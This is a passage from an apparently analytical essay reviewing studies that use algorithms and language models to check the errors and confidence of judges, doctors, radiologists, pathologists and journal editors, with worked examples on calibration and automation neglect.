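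The researchers nicknamed this the "missed study", and the senior author said the AI had found signs that pathologists did not observe. But many of the signs were in the tissue around the glands, which had less smooth muscle and more collagen. Pathologists diagnose prostate cancer from the glands themselves and have no accepted rule for diagnosing it from collagen. The needle may also have missed a tumour by a few millimetres, in which case a pathologist who called the sample benign described it correctly.

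As with interval cancers, someone would have to find cancer on the original slides before calling the first diagnoses errors. The AI's result could still help doctors decide which men to examine again sooner, though most of its warnings might be false. If 50 of 1,000 men with benign biopsies later developed a significant cancer, an AI this accurate would flag 46 of them and about 304 of the other 950.

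## What has algorithmic checking shown beyond scans and slides?

Bail decisions are harder to check than biopsy diagnoses, because a slide can be re-examined whatever the pathologist decides. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come to court, and she may have information about him that an algorithm lacks. Researchers have found ways around both problems. Their studies of American judges and emergency doctors found errors in both directions. Some high-risk people were released or sent home, and some low-risk people were jailed or tested unnecessarily. More recently, language models have found errors in Kenyan clinics and in published research. None of these studies recorded how sure the experts were, so they are better evidence of error than of overconfidence.

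### When the decision hides the outcome

Tennis and baseball officials are comparatively easy to audit because a tracking system can measure every ball, whatever the official calls. Bail judges are harder to audit because we can only observe whether a defendant misses court if the judge releases them. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court. Her record would look the same whether she jailed the 20 worst risks or 20 people who would all have turned up.

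If a court assigns cases more or less at random, researchers can learn more by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. An algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released, and court records show whether each of them appeared. If six did not, the algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge but left only 12 missed appearances instead of 14.

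The comparison also limits how many of the strict judge's jailed defendants would have missed court. Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 18 missed court and ten were jailed, so at most 28 would have missed court if everyone had been released. The strict judge's 100 defendants should be similar, and 14 of those she released missed court. So at most 14 of the 20 she jailed, or 70%, would have missed court if released.

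In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) uses limits like this to test whether a judge misjudges risk. Suppose a judge predicts accurately and jails anyone whose chance of missing court is above her personal threshold. Whether she is strict or lenient, and even if she knows things that aren't in the file, everyone she releases is below her threshold and everyone she jails is above it. So no group she releases should miss court more often than a group she jails would have if released.

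Suppose a judge released some defendants with long records, who then missed court 50% of the time, and jailed some first-time defendants, who would have missed it at most 30% of the time. No single risk threshold could explain both decisions, so she must have misjudged the risk.

The test requires an assumption about what the judge cares about. If she could apply a different threshold to every kind of defendant, she could justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan therefore lets the threshold vary with a few characteristics, such as race and age, and assumes that other recorded facts affect only her prediction. This assumption could be wrong. For example, a judge who releases parents for their children's sake, knowing that they often miss court, might fail the test without misjudging their risk.

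### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied an algorithm to about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. In a simulation, basing release decisions on the algorithm's predictions could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

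These gains come from jailing some defendants whom the judges released and releasing some whom they jailed. The evidence that the judges erred is stronger for the defendants they released, because those defendants' behaviour is on record. The simulation had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

Rambachan also points out that the study pooled the judges, which only works if they all have the same priorities and equally good private information. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) instead tested the 25 busiest judges separately. Each had heard at least 5,000 cases. Between five and eight judges failed, depending on which characteristics the test allowed to affect their thresholds. These counts are corrected for the chance failures that can occur when testing 25 judges. Without that correction, 12 to 14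 failed. The judges who passed may also have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect.

The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The judges underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Automating only the decisions at these extremes would have done at least as well as the judges. Automating every decision might have made things worse, depending on how much weight one gives to jailing someone needlessly.

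Underreaction is a systematic error, but it doesn't look like ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, whereas these judges acted as if defendants' risks were more alike than they were. The judges may still have been overconfident about something else, such as their ability to read a defendant's manner in court. That would have led them to give too little weight to the facts in the file and to make much the same decisions. The data also predate New York's 2019 change to its bail law.

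### Testing for heart attack

Emergency doctors have a similar problem, because only the patients they test get a test result. But an untreated heart attack often has visible consequences within weeks, so researchers can learn something about the untested patients too.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm to use what was known when a patient arrived to predict whether a test would find a blocked heart artery that needed treatment. They compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about patients it had not trained on.

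Doctors ordered tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received treatment. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which seems reasonable, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common cutoff for cost-effectiveness. For the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved.

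The doctors also tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. This is a discrepancy rather than an error, and the doctors had good reasons for some of it. If the algorithm had been right about the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times as many as the doctors found. The researchers thought this implausible. When they gave another model the heart tracings (ECGs) that doctors had seen, its risk estimate fell for every highest-risk untested patient who had an ECG.

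Among the untested patients in the two highest-risk bands, 8.3% had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when this risk is above 2%.

The researchers had excluded patients with signs of frailty, so it is unlikely that the doctors recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment. Many of the remaining patients hadn't even had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. Testing rates also varied between shifts. For patients in general, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to their health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%.

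This is strong evidence that doctors err in both directions. Payment for each test could explain why they test too much, but not why they also miss high-risk patients. It is also evidence that they are inconsistent, since a patient's chance of being tested depended on who was on duty. The doctors seemed to consider too few risk factors and give too much weight to obvious ones such as chest pain.

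The evidence on overconfidence is weaker. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed in their model that doctors don't know about their errors, but they didn't measure the doctors' confidence. A doctor who doesn't order an ECG may be too sure that the patient's heart is fine, or may never have thought about the heart.

### Judges who override a risk score

The New York judges and the emergency doctors never saw the algorithm's predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they can override. For each judge, the researchers estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released the same share of people, so no judge is rated worse just for being strict or lenient. They used the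 records of more lenient judges to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

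The weaker judges were also less consistent. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

These overrides are a clear case of automation neglect, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. They also suggest overconfidence, because a judge who overrides a better forecaster seems to overvalue her own information. But she may be trying to avoid blame, since people may fault her if a released defendant commits a violent crime but won't notice if she jails someone harmless.

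Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation, and found evidence that concern about blame affects their decisions. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges' reputations if a defendant went on to offend. If so, a judge's decision reflects her concern about blame as well as her beliefs about the defendant, and we can't infer her confidence from it.

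### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks these officers' work during the visit. When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can ignore the advice.

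From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have raised. The study covered 39,579 visits (the paper's abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to the lower number). A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and cover the period after a one-month introduction.

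| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but they often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the error rates. Some of that difference may still reflect better record-keeping, because the physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes.

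The officers took little notice of the alerts at first, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. They also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which any section's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45–50%. They may have learned partly to write notes that passed the software's checks, though the physicians' ratings suggest that their care improved too.

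Many officers were surprised by how they ranked against their colleagues. This may be a sign of overplacement, the tendency to rank oneself too high, but Penda had not asked them to guess their rank beforehand. The ranking also measured how they responded to alerts rather than how often they were right.

The AI also made many mistakes. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final diagnostic signal was green, and no significant diagnostic error in 54% of visits where it was red. In three safety reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was worth running.

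*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of that trial. A Penda team co-authored the paper, but most of the researchers were from elsewhere. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who were again randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial didn't show that patients did better with AI, although reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect.

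An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged their response justified in only 28% of cases. In at least 634 of the 716 cases where it judged the response unjustified, it had approved the advice.

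This looks like large-scale automation neglect. It is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because an officer may ignore good advice when the queue is long or the patient has already left for the pharmacy. Some officers admit they needed the help. One told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if she hadn't had the tool. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

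### Errors in published research

Published papers are easier to check than bail decisions, since the evidence of a mistake is often in the paper itself. In *To Err Is Human*, reviewers confirmed 83% of the mistakes that the AI flagged, though seeing its flags may have made them more likely to agree. They considered only about a third of the confirmed mistakes substantive, an average of 1.4 per paper.

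Tests with planted errors show how much these systems can miss. In *FLAWS* (2025), no model could locate more than half of the errors planted in a set of computer science papers, even with ten attempts at each. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got better results with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how much work it would take to check everything the systems flagged.

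Results also depend on the model and its instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 errors, and neither detected when a paper reported a trend backwards. One found fewer than 20% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 25% when told to verify the paper's claims.

These studies show that published papers contain errors, including self-contradictions. But most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, and an author who gets a cross-reference wrong may still be right to trust her main result. To find out whether authors are overconfident, researchers would have to ask them how many mistakes they expect in a paper before showing them the AI's list.

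## Do the findings show overconfidence, or only error?

Most of the findings show only error. Hospitals and laboratories that check experts with AI can count mistakes, but they rarely record how sure the expert was. A few studies recorded confidence or inferred it from the wording of reports. They suggest that experts are often too sure of their firmest statements and that confidence is a weak guide to accuracy, but how overconfident experts are remains uncertain.

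To show that an expert is overconfident, a researcher needs to know how sure the expert was before seeing the AI's answer in each of many cases, and has to find that the expert's average confidence was higher than their accuracy. The cases must include those the expert got right, because even a perfectly calibrated expert is sometimes wrong and would look overconfident if only the errors were counted.

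### How sure would the expert have to be?

A high miss rate does not mean that an expert was too sure of her negative reports. Her confidence in them should match the share of negative reports that are right, which can be very high even if she misses much of the disease. The counts from three AI checks illustrate this:

| Check | Share of known disease missed | Share of negative reports that were right |
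|---|---|---|
| Brin and colleagues, lung clots on heart scans | 45% | 99.3% |
| Imaging Technology News, brain aneurysms | 28% | 98.5% |
| Santa-Rosario and colleagues, prostate biopsies | 2.7% | 96.9% |

The radiologists missed nearly half of the known lung clots, yet a radiologist who felt 99% sure of each negative report would have been well calibrated. One who felt completely certain would have been overconfident by less than one percentage point. The pathologists missed a far smaller share of the cancers, but their negative diagnoses were the least reliable of the three because prostate biopsies so often contain cancer. A pathologist who felt 99% sure of every benign diagnosis would have been overconfident by about two points.

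The right-hand figures are somewhat too high because they leave out disease that both the expert and the AI missed. An average over all negative reports can also hide serious overconfidence about the difficult ones. Suppose all ten missed clots were among 100 doubtful scans, and the radiologist was 98% sure of her report on each. She was right about 90 of them, so she was overconfident by eight points on those scans. Detecting this would require a confidence rating for each scan.

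### Misses that involve no overconfidence

Some misses happen because the radiologist is tired or has too many scans to read. Fatigue lowers her accuracy, but it makes her overconfident only if her confidence doesn't fall as well. Other misses happen because the lesion is barely visible or not visible at all. *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) attributes much of the uncertainty in radiology to the limits of imaging and to variation in how scans turn out. A radiologist who knows these limits can miss a hidden tumour and still be right about how often she misses one.

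She may also accept some misses on purpose. Suppose she considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a false alarm. She should then recall a woman whenever the chance of cancer is above:

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%

If a radiologist puts a woman's chance of cancer at 4%, the radiologist should not recall her. About four in every 100 such women will have cancer, and an AI check may later count those four as misses even though the radiologist judged the risk correctly.

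Radiologists can also have different thresholds for reporting a finding because they fear different mistakes. RSNA, the North American radiology society, describes some who report too much because they dread missing something serious, and others who report too little because they dread false alarms. A radiologist can have either habit without misjudging how likely the disease is.

### Separating skill from caution

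Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. They studied chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads a scan. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases, so some of them must have been worse at telling who had it.

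In their model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Radiologists consider missing a case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly report pneumonia on weaker evidence. A radiologist who does this because she knows her limits is not overconfident.

But we can't tell from the diagnoses alone whether she knows her limits. A radiologist who overestimates her skill will see less need for caution and report pneumonia only on stronger evidence. Her record could look the same as that of a colleague who judges her own skill correctly but worries less about missing cases. Someone would have to ask each of them for a probability to tell them apart.

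In *X-Raying Experts*, Shreekumar (2024) looked for mistakes that no threshold could explain. He used software to extract what radiologists had written about patients' hearts in chest X-ray reports, and compared this with an algorithm's predictions. Blood tests, given for reasons unrelated to the radiologist's reading, showed how healthy each heart was. He found that at least 55% of the radiologists predictably described healthier hearts as worse than sicker ones. An earlier draft put the figure at 46%, so the estimate depends somewhat on choices in the analysis.

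A more cautious radiologist may call more hearts abnormal, but caution doesn't explain ranking a healthy heart as more likely to be abnormal than a sick one. Such rankings are therefore real errors of judgement. If every radiologist matched the best clinical practice, false negatives would fall by 20% and false positives by 2%. Matching the algorithm would cut false negatives by a further 12% and false positives by another 2%.

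The radiologists reacted too weakly to signs of risk in general, much as the New York judges did. They did not give too much weight to striking features, though the medical literature often explains errors that way. This pattern is evidence of poor discrimination rather than overconfidence, because a radiologist can rank patients badly and still know that her ranking is unreliable.

### Confidence in the wording of reports

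Radiologists leave some record of their confidence in phrases such as "likely pneumonia" or "possibly edema" (edema is fluid in the lungs). *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used these phrases to measure calibration in ordinary hospital work. It compared 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each covering a chest X-ray and a CT scan of the same patient within 12 hours. It treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the right answer, since CT shows the chest in three dimensions and more detail.

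The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to list the diseases mentioned in each report and the phrase expressing how likely each one was. In a survey, 142 radiologists had differed in how they understood such phrases, so the researchers gave each phrase a spread of probabilities instead of a single value.

Each report then counts partly towards several bands of confidence. Suppose that half of the spread for "likely" falls between 70% and 80%, along with a tenth of the spread for "may represent". Radiologists wrote "likely" in 100 reports, of which CT confirmed 60, and "may represent" in another 100, of which it confirmed 40. The share confirmed in that band is:

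(0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) ÷ (0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 100) = 34 ÷ 60 = 57%

The phrases in this band express about 75% confidence, so the radiologists in the example were overconfident by about 18 points. The researchers did the same calculation with 100 narrow bands.

They found that radiologists were generally overconfident when they used words expressing high certainty, such as "likely", and underconfident when they used words expressing low certainty, such as "possibly". Radiologists also tended to be overconfident about infection, which is often ambiguous on an X-ray, and underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung. Individual radiologists differed in the phrases they favoured and in their patterns of miscalibration.

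Wang and colleagues use "underconfident" in an unusual sense. They measured confidence that the disease was present, so a radiologist counts as underconfident if the disease turns up more often than her words imply. Suppose she writes "possibly", meaning 30%, and CT finds the disease in 45% of those patients. She is underconfident by their measure, but she was also 70% sure that the disease was absent and right only 55% of the time, which is overconfidence in the usual sense.

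To correct underconfidence about atelectasis, the paper suggests that radiologists sometimes write "may" instead of "absent". (A figure caption has "present" instead of "absent", but replacing "present" with "may" would make the underconfidence worse.) A radiologist who writes "absent" when CT often finds the disease has been too sure of a negative reading, and a later check would count some of those readings as misses.

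The results seem to show overconfidence at both ends of the scale, but the method would produce some of this pattern even if the radiologists were perfectly calibrated. Suppose "likely" means 75% on average, with a spread from 60% to 90%, and CT confirms 75 of 100 "likely" reports. The method distributes all 100 reports across the whole spread, so the share confirmed is 75% at every confidence level within it. That looks like overconfidence around 85% and underconfidence around 65%. Overlap with other phrases reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

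The language model's mistakes shift the results in the same direction. In a test on about 150 hand-labelled reports, the model extracted 97% of items correctly from X-ray reports and 91% from CT reports. If every mistake on the CT reports turned a yes into a no or the reverse, a disease that CT confirmed 90% of the time would appear to be confirmed only 83% of the time.

The choice of patients may exaggerate overconfidence further. The 2,662 pairs came from the records of about 70,000 patients, and most people who have a chest X-ray don't have a CT scan within 12 hours. If an X-ray report describes an obvious pneumonia and the patient's symptoms fit, the doctor may start treatment without a CT scan. She is more likely to order one if something doesn't fit. Firm X-ray reports that can be checked against a CT scan would then be wrong more often than firm reports in general.

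CT reports are also opinions, and they contain hedges such as "likely" and "possibly", which the researchers counted as partial confirmation. The radiologist reading the CT scan may have seen the X-ray report and agreed too readily, which would make the first radiologist look better calibrated than she was. The patient's condition can also change between the scans. Treatment can clear fluid from the lungs within hours, so an X-ray report of edema might have been right even though the CT scan showed none.

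Finally, the survey shows what radiologists generally understand by a phrase, which may differ from what the writer meant. A radiologist who writes "likely" when she feels 60% sure will look overconfident if her colleagues take it to mean 75%. This is a communication problem, though it still matters to the doctor who acts on the report.

The differences between diseases are more convincing than the overall pattern, because the same method produced opposite results for infection and atelectasis. The method could also be useful for giving radiologists feedback. The researchers used half of the reports to find better phrases, such as "may" in place of "present" or "likely" for edema, and these substitutions improved calibration in the other half. They did not test whether radiologists would accept or could follow this advice.

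### Recorded probabilities and the benefit from AI

Asking experts for probabilities avoids having to interpret their words. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses 314,400 probabilities from an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed 324 patients' X-rays for 15 kinds of finding, with and without AI predictions. A radiologist who gives a 20% chance of pneumonia counts here as answering "no" with 80% confidence. Her calibration gap is the absolute difference between her average confidence and her accuracy.

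AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. In their original analysis, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar attribute the lack of an overall benefit partly to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight. Among radiologists who were similarly accurate without AI, those whose calibration gap was one standard deviation smaller (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about 0.5 percentage points more from AI, which is as large as the average gain.

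A plausible reason for this is that someone who knows how often she is wrong should be readier to accept help. But a small average gap doesn't show that she knows which of her answers are wrong. The result may mainly reflect that, among equally accurate radiologists, the less confident ones listen more.

The evidence linking calibration to the benefit from AI is also fragile. Calibration on its own had almost no relationship with the benefit, and the link appeared only after the analysis held accuracy fixed. It was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.026) but not when every radiologist had equal weight (p = 0.054). The result was weaker with expected calibration error (p = 0.24) and with a measure that distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence (p = 0.12). The analysis was not preregistered, and its author had co-written the earlier study of non-experts that found the same pattern.

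A new experiment is therefore needed to confirm the link. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that radiologists are typically overconfident, because the main measure gives the same score to a radiologist who is ten points too sure and one who is ten points too doubtful. The 90% accuracy is also a poor measure of how often the radiologists recognised disease, because most of the 15 findings are presumably absent from any one X-ray.

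### Confidence and experience on brain scans

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 consultant radiologists from six London hospitals on a harder task. Doctors often inject a contrast dye before a brain scan because some tumours light up with it. The radiologists saw only scans taken without the dye and had to predict whether the patient had a tumour that would light up. Each judged 100 cases, half of which had such a tumour, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the predictions against scans taken with the dye.

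Working alone, the radiologists were right about 70% of the time, and their average confidence was 6.9 out of 10. Their confidence ratings, like the internists', are not probabilities, so they cannot show overconfidence. The ratings tracked accuracy only weakly, averaging 7.1 when the radiologists were right and 6.4 when they were wrong.

More experienced radiologists were more confident, but not detectably more accurate. Years of experience explained about half of the variation in average confidence (R² = 0.51). They explained 16% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if practice without feedback builds confidence faster than skill. But with only 11 radiologists, the study could have missed a real relationship between experience and accuracy.

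Within a week, the radiologists judged the same cases again with an AI's prediction. Accuracy rose to 74%, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew from 0.7 points to 1.5. The radiologists probably used the AI's agreement or disagreement to decide which answers to doubt. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time, because every radiologist worked without the AI first.

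The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, at 82%, but its confidence was a much worse guide to its mistakes. It gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong and an average of 9.8 on those it got right. When the researchers combined its predictions with the radiologists' answers and confidence ratings, confidence in wrong answers fell to 6.7 and accuracy rose to 84%. The radiologists' responses were more useful than the AI's own confidence for deciding which of its answers to doubt.

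The task was unusual, because radiologists normally use the dye when they need to know whether a tumour will light up. An error on this task differs from missing a tumour in ordinary work, and radiologists may judge their own reliability better on tasks they do every day.

### Editors judging research

Confidence was an even poorer guide to accuracy in a study of academic editors. Gong, Li and Zhou (*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, 2026) gave 48 journal editors and editorial board members short descriptions of management research. Each read eight descriptions, guessed which of four tiers of journal had published the work, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. On average, they were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were not detectably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.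 Career stage and familiarity with the topic didn't predict accuracy either.

This shows poor discrimination but cannot establish overconfidence. An editor who felt about 36% sure of every answer would have been well calibrated, and the five-point confidence scores don't show whether any editor felt that way. With only 384 ratings, the study could also have missed a modest relationship between confidence and accuracy.

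Calling the wrong guesses errors is also questionable. The researchers removed the methods and results from the descriptions, leaving only the research question and the theory behind it. Editors normally see the whole paper, and good work on a dull question can reach a top journal. The "right answer" was the decision of other editors and reviewers, and the 48 agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance.

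AI models varied widely on the same task. A small model that the researchers trained on past publication records placed 59.2% of the management papers correctly, and models trained this way were more confident when they were right in all eight fields tested. GPT-5.5, without that training, averaged 32.4% accuracy across the eight fields and was severely overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.63. The researchers could make this comparison because the models' confidence came as probabilities. They had not asked the editors for probabilities.

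## How do experts respond when a machine contradicts or reviews them?

Experts do change their minds when an AI contradicts them, but often by less than its accuracy warrants, and they struggle to tell its correct warnings from its false alarms. They also behave differently when they know a machine may overrule them. Tennis officials in that position made different kinds of mistakes, with no clear change in the total number.

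### Arbitrators who overruled an AI

Warren and colleagues found that arbitration erased most of an AI's advantage in breast screening. Using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, they compared the two people who had originally read each mammogram with a pair in which an AI replaced the second person. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 recruited readers looked at the mammogram together and decided whether to recall the woman. The recruited readers arbitrated 8,732 cases and could see which opinions came from the AI.

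The table shows the share of cancers that led to a recall, first counting a recall by either reader and then after arbitration.

| When the cancer was originally found | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screens (136 interval cancers) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
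| At the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

With the AI as second reader, arbitration reduced false alarms as intended, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But before arbitration, the AI had roughly doubled the number of interval cancers that led to a recall, and arbitration removed most of that gain.

The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. Of these, 80 were cancers that the original screening had missed (28 interval cancers and 52 found at the next screen), or about three-quarters of the missed cancers that the AI had flagged. The arbitrators also overruled 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124), so they dismissed its correct warnings of missed cancers roughly as often as its false ones. They did much better with cancers that the original screening had found, overruling the AI on only 13.

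The arbitrators had reasons other than stubbornness to dismiss some of these flags. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looks at the marked spot, sees healthy tissue and dismisses the flag has judged that spot correctly. In another 20 cases the AI marked the cancer but also at least one other spot, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. In 24 cases it marked only the cancer. These 24 are the most likely to be errors by the arbitrators, although some of the cancers may have been too faint to justify a recall.

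The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for some women, which the AI didn't use. Three-quarters of the women whose cancers they dismissed had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the women sent to arbitration in the AI version. An arbitrator who saw that a spot hadn't changed had a reason to discount the AI's warning. The software drew boxes around suspicious spots but gave no score for how suspicious each one was. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more and one did not trust it at all.

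When both readers were human, arbitrators still discarded about 59% of the correct recalls for interval and next-screen cancers, compared with 75% when one reader was the AI. The AI's misplaced marks could explain much of this difference.

### Readers who knew that the first opinion came from an AI

People may treat an opinion differently just because it comes from an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with four radiologists, who acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The study randomized whether the first opinion on each case came from an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. Every first opinion appeared as the same kind of box on the image.

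When the AI had read first, the second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings if they knew the first reader was an AI and in 13.6% if they didn't (p = 0.029). They had studied a summary of the AI's common mistakes, so knowing the source may have helped them know what to look for. They rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses.

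The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a human did, after adjusting for whether the first opinion was right. This was mostly because second readers were more likely to reject the AI's false alarms than a human's. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked.

Putting the AI first also lowered final accuracy, from 85.0% to 80.8%, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers accepted many of them. Radiologists may behave differently in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and most flags are false. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

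### Automation neglect

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how experts weigh an AI's opinion. The AI diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the 227 radiologists who took part. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's own reading in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

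When the experts could see the AI's prediction, the average gap between their estimate and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the prediction did not improve their answers overall, because its benefits and harms cancelled out. It improved their answers when they were unsure and worsened them when they were already confident that a finding was absent. It also helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

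To explain this, the researchers fitted a formula for how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, so that a 20% chance of disease is 1 to 4, or 0.25:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^d

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient doesn't. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, so the AI gets too little weight compared with the radiologist's own reading. Automation bias, in this formula, means b is larger than d.

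Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI then gives a warning that is six times as likely when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. If she hadn't noticed what the AI detected, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a 60% chance. If her b is 0.5 and her d is 1, she instead multiplies her odds by the square root of six, which raises them to only 0.61, a 38% chance, and she may leave pneumonia out of her report.

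If this were the radiologist's only mistake, AI would still help, because she would adjust her judgment in the right direction and never too far. The researchers needed a second mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect, to explain why AI sometimes did harm. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the AI's warning may rest on a shadow she has already taken into account, and she then counts that shadow twice.

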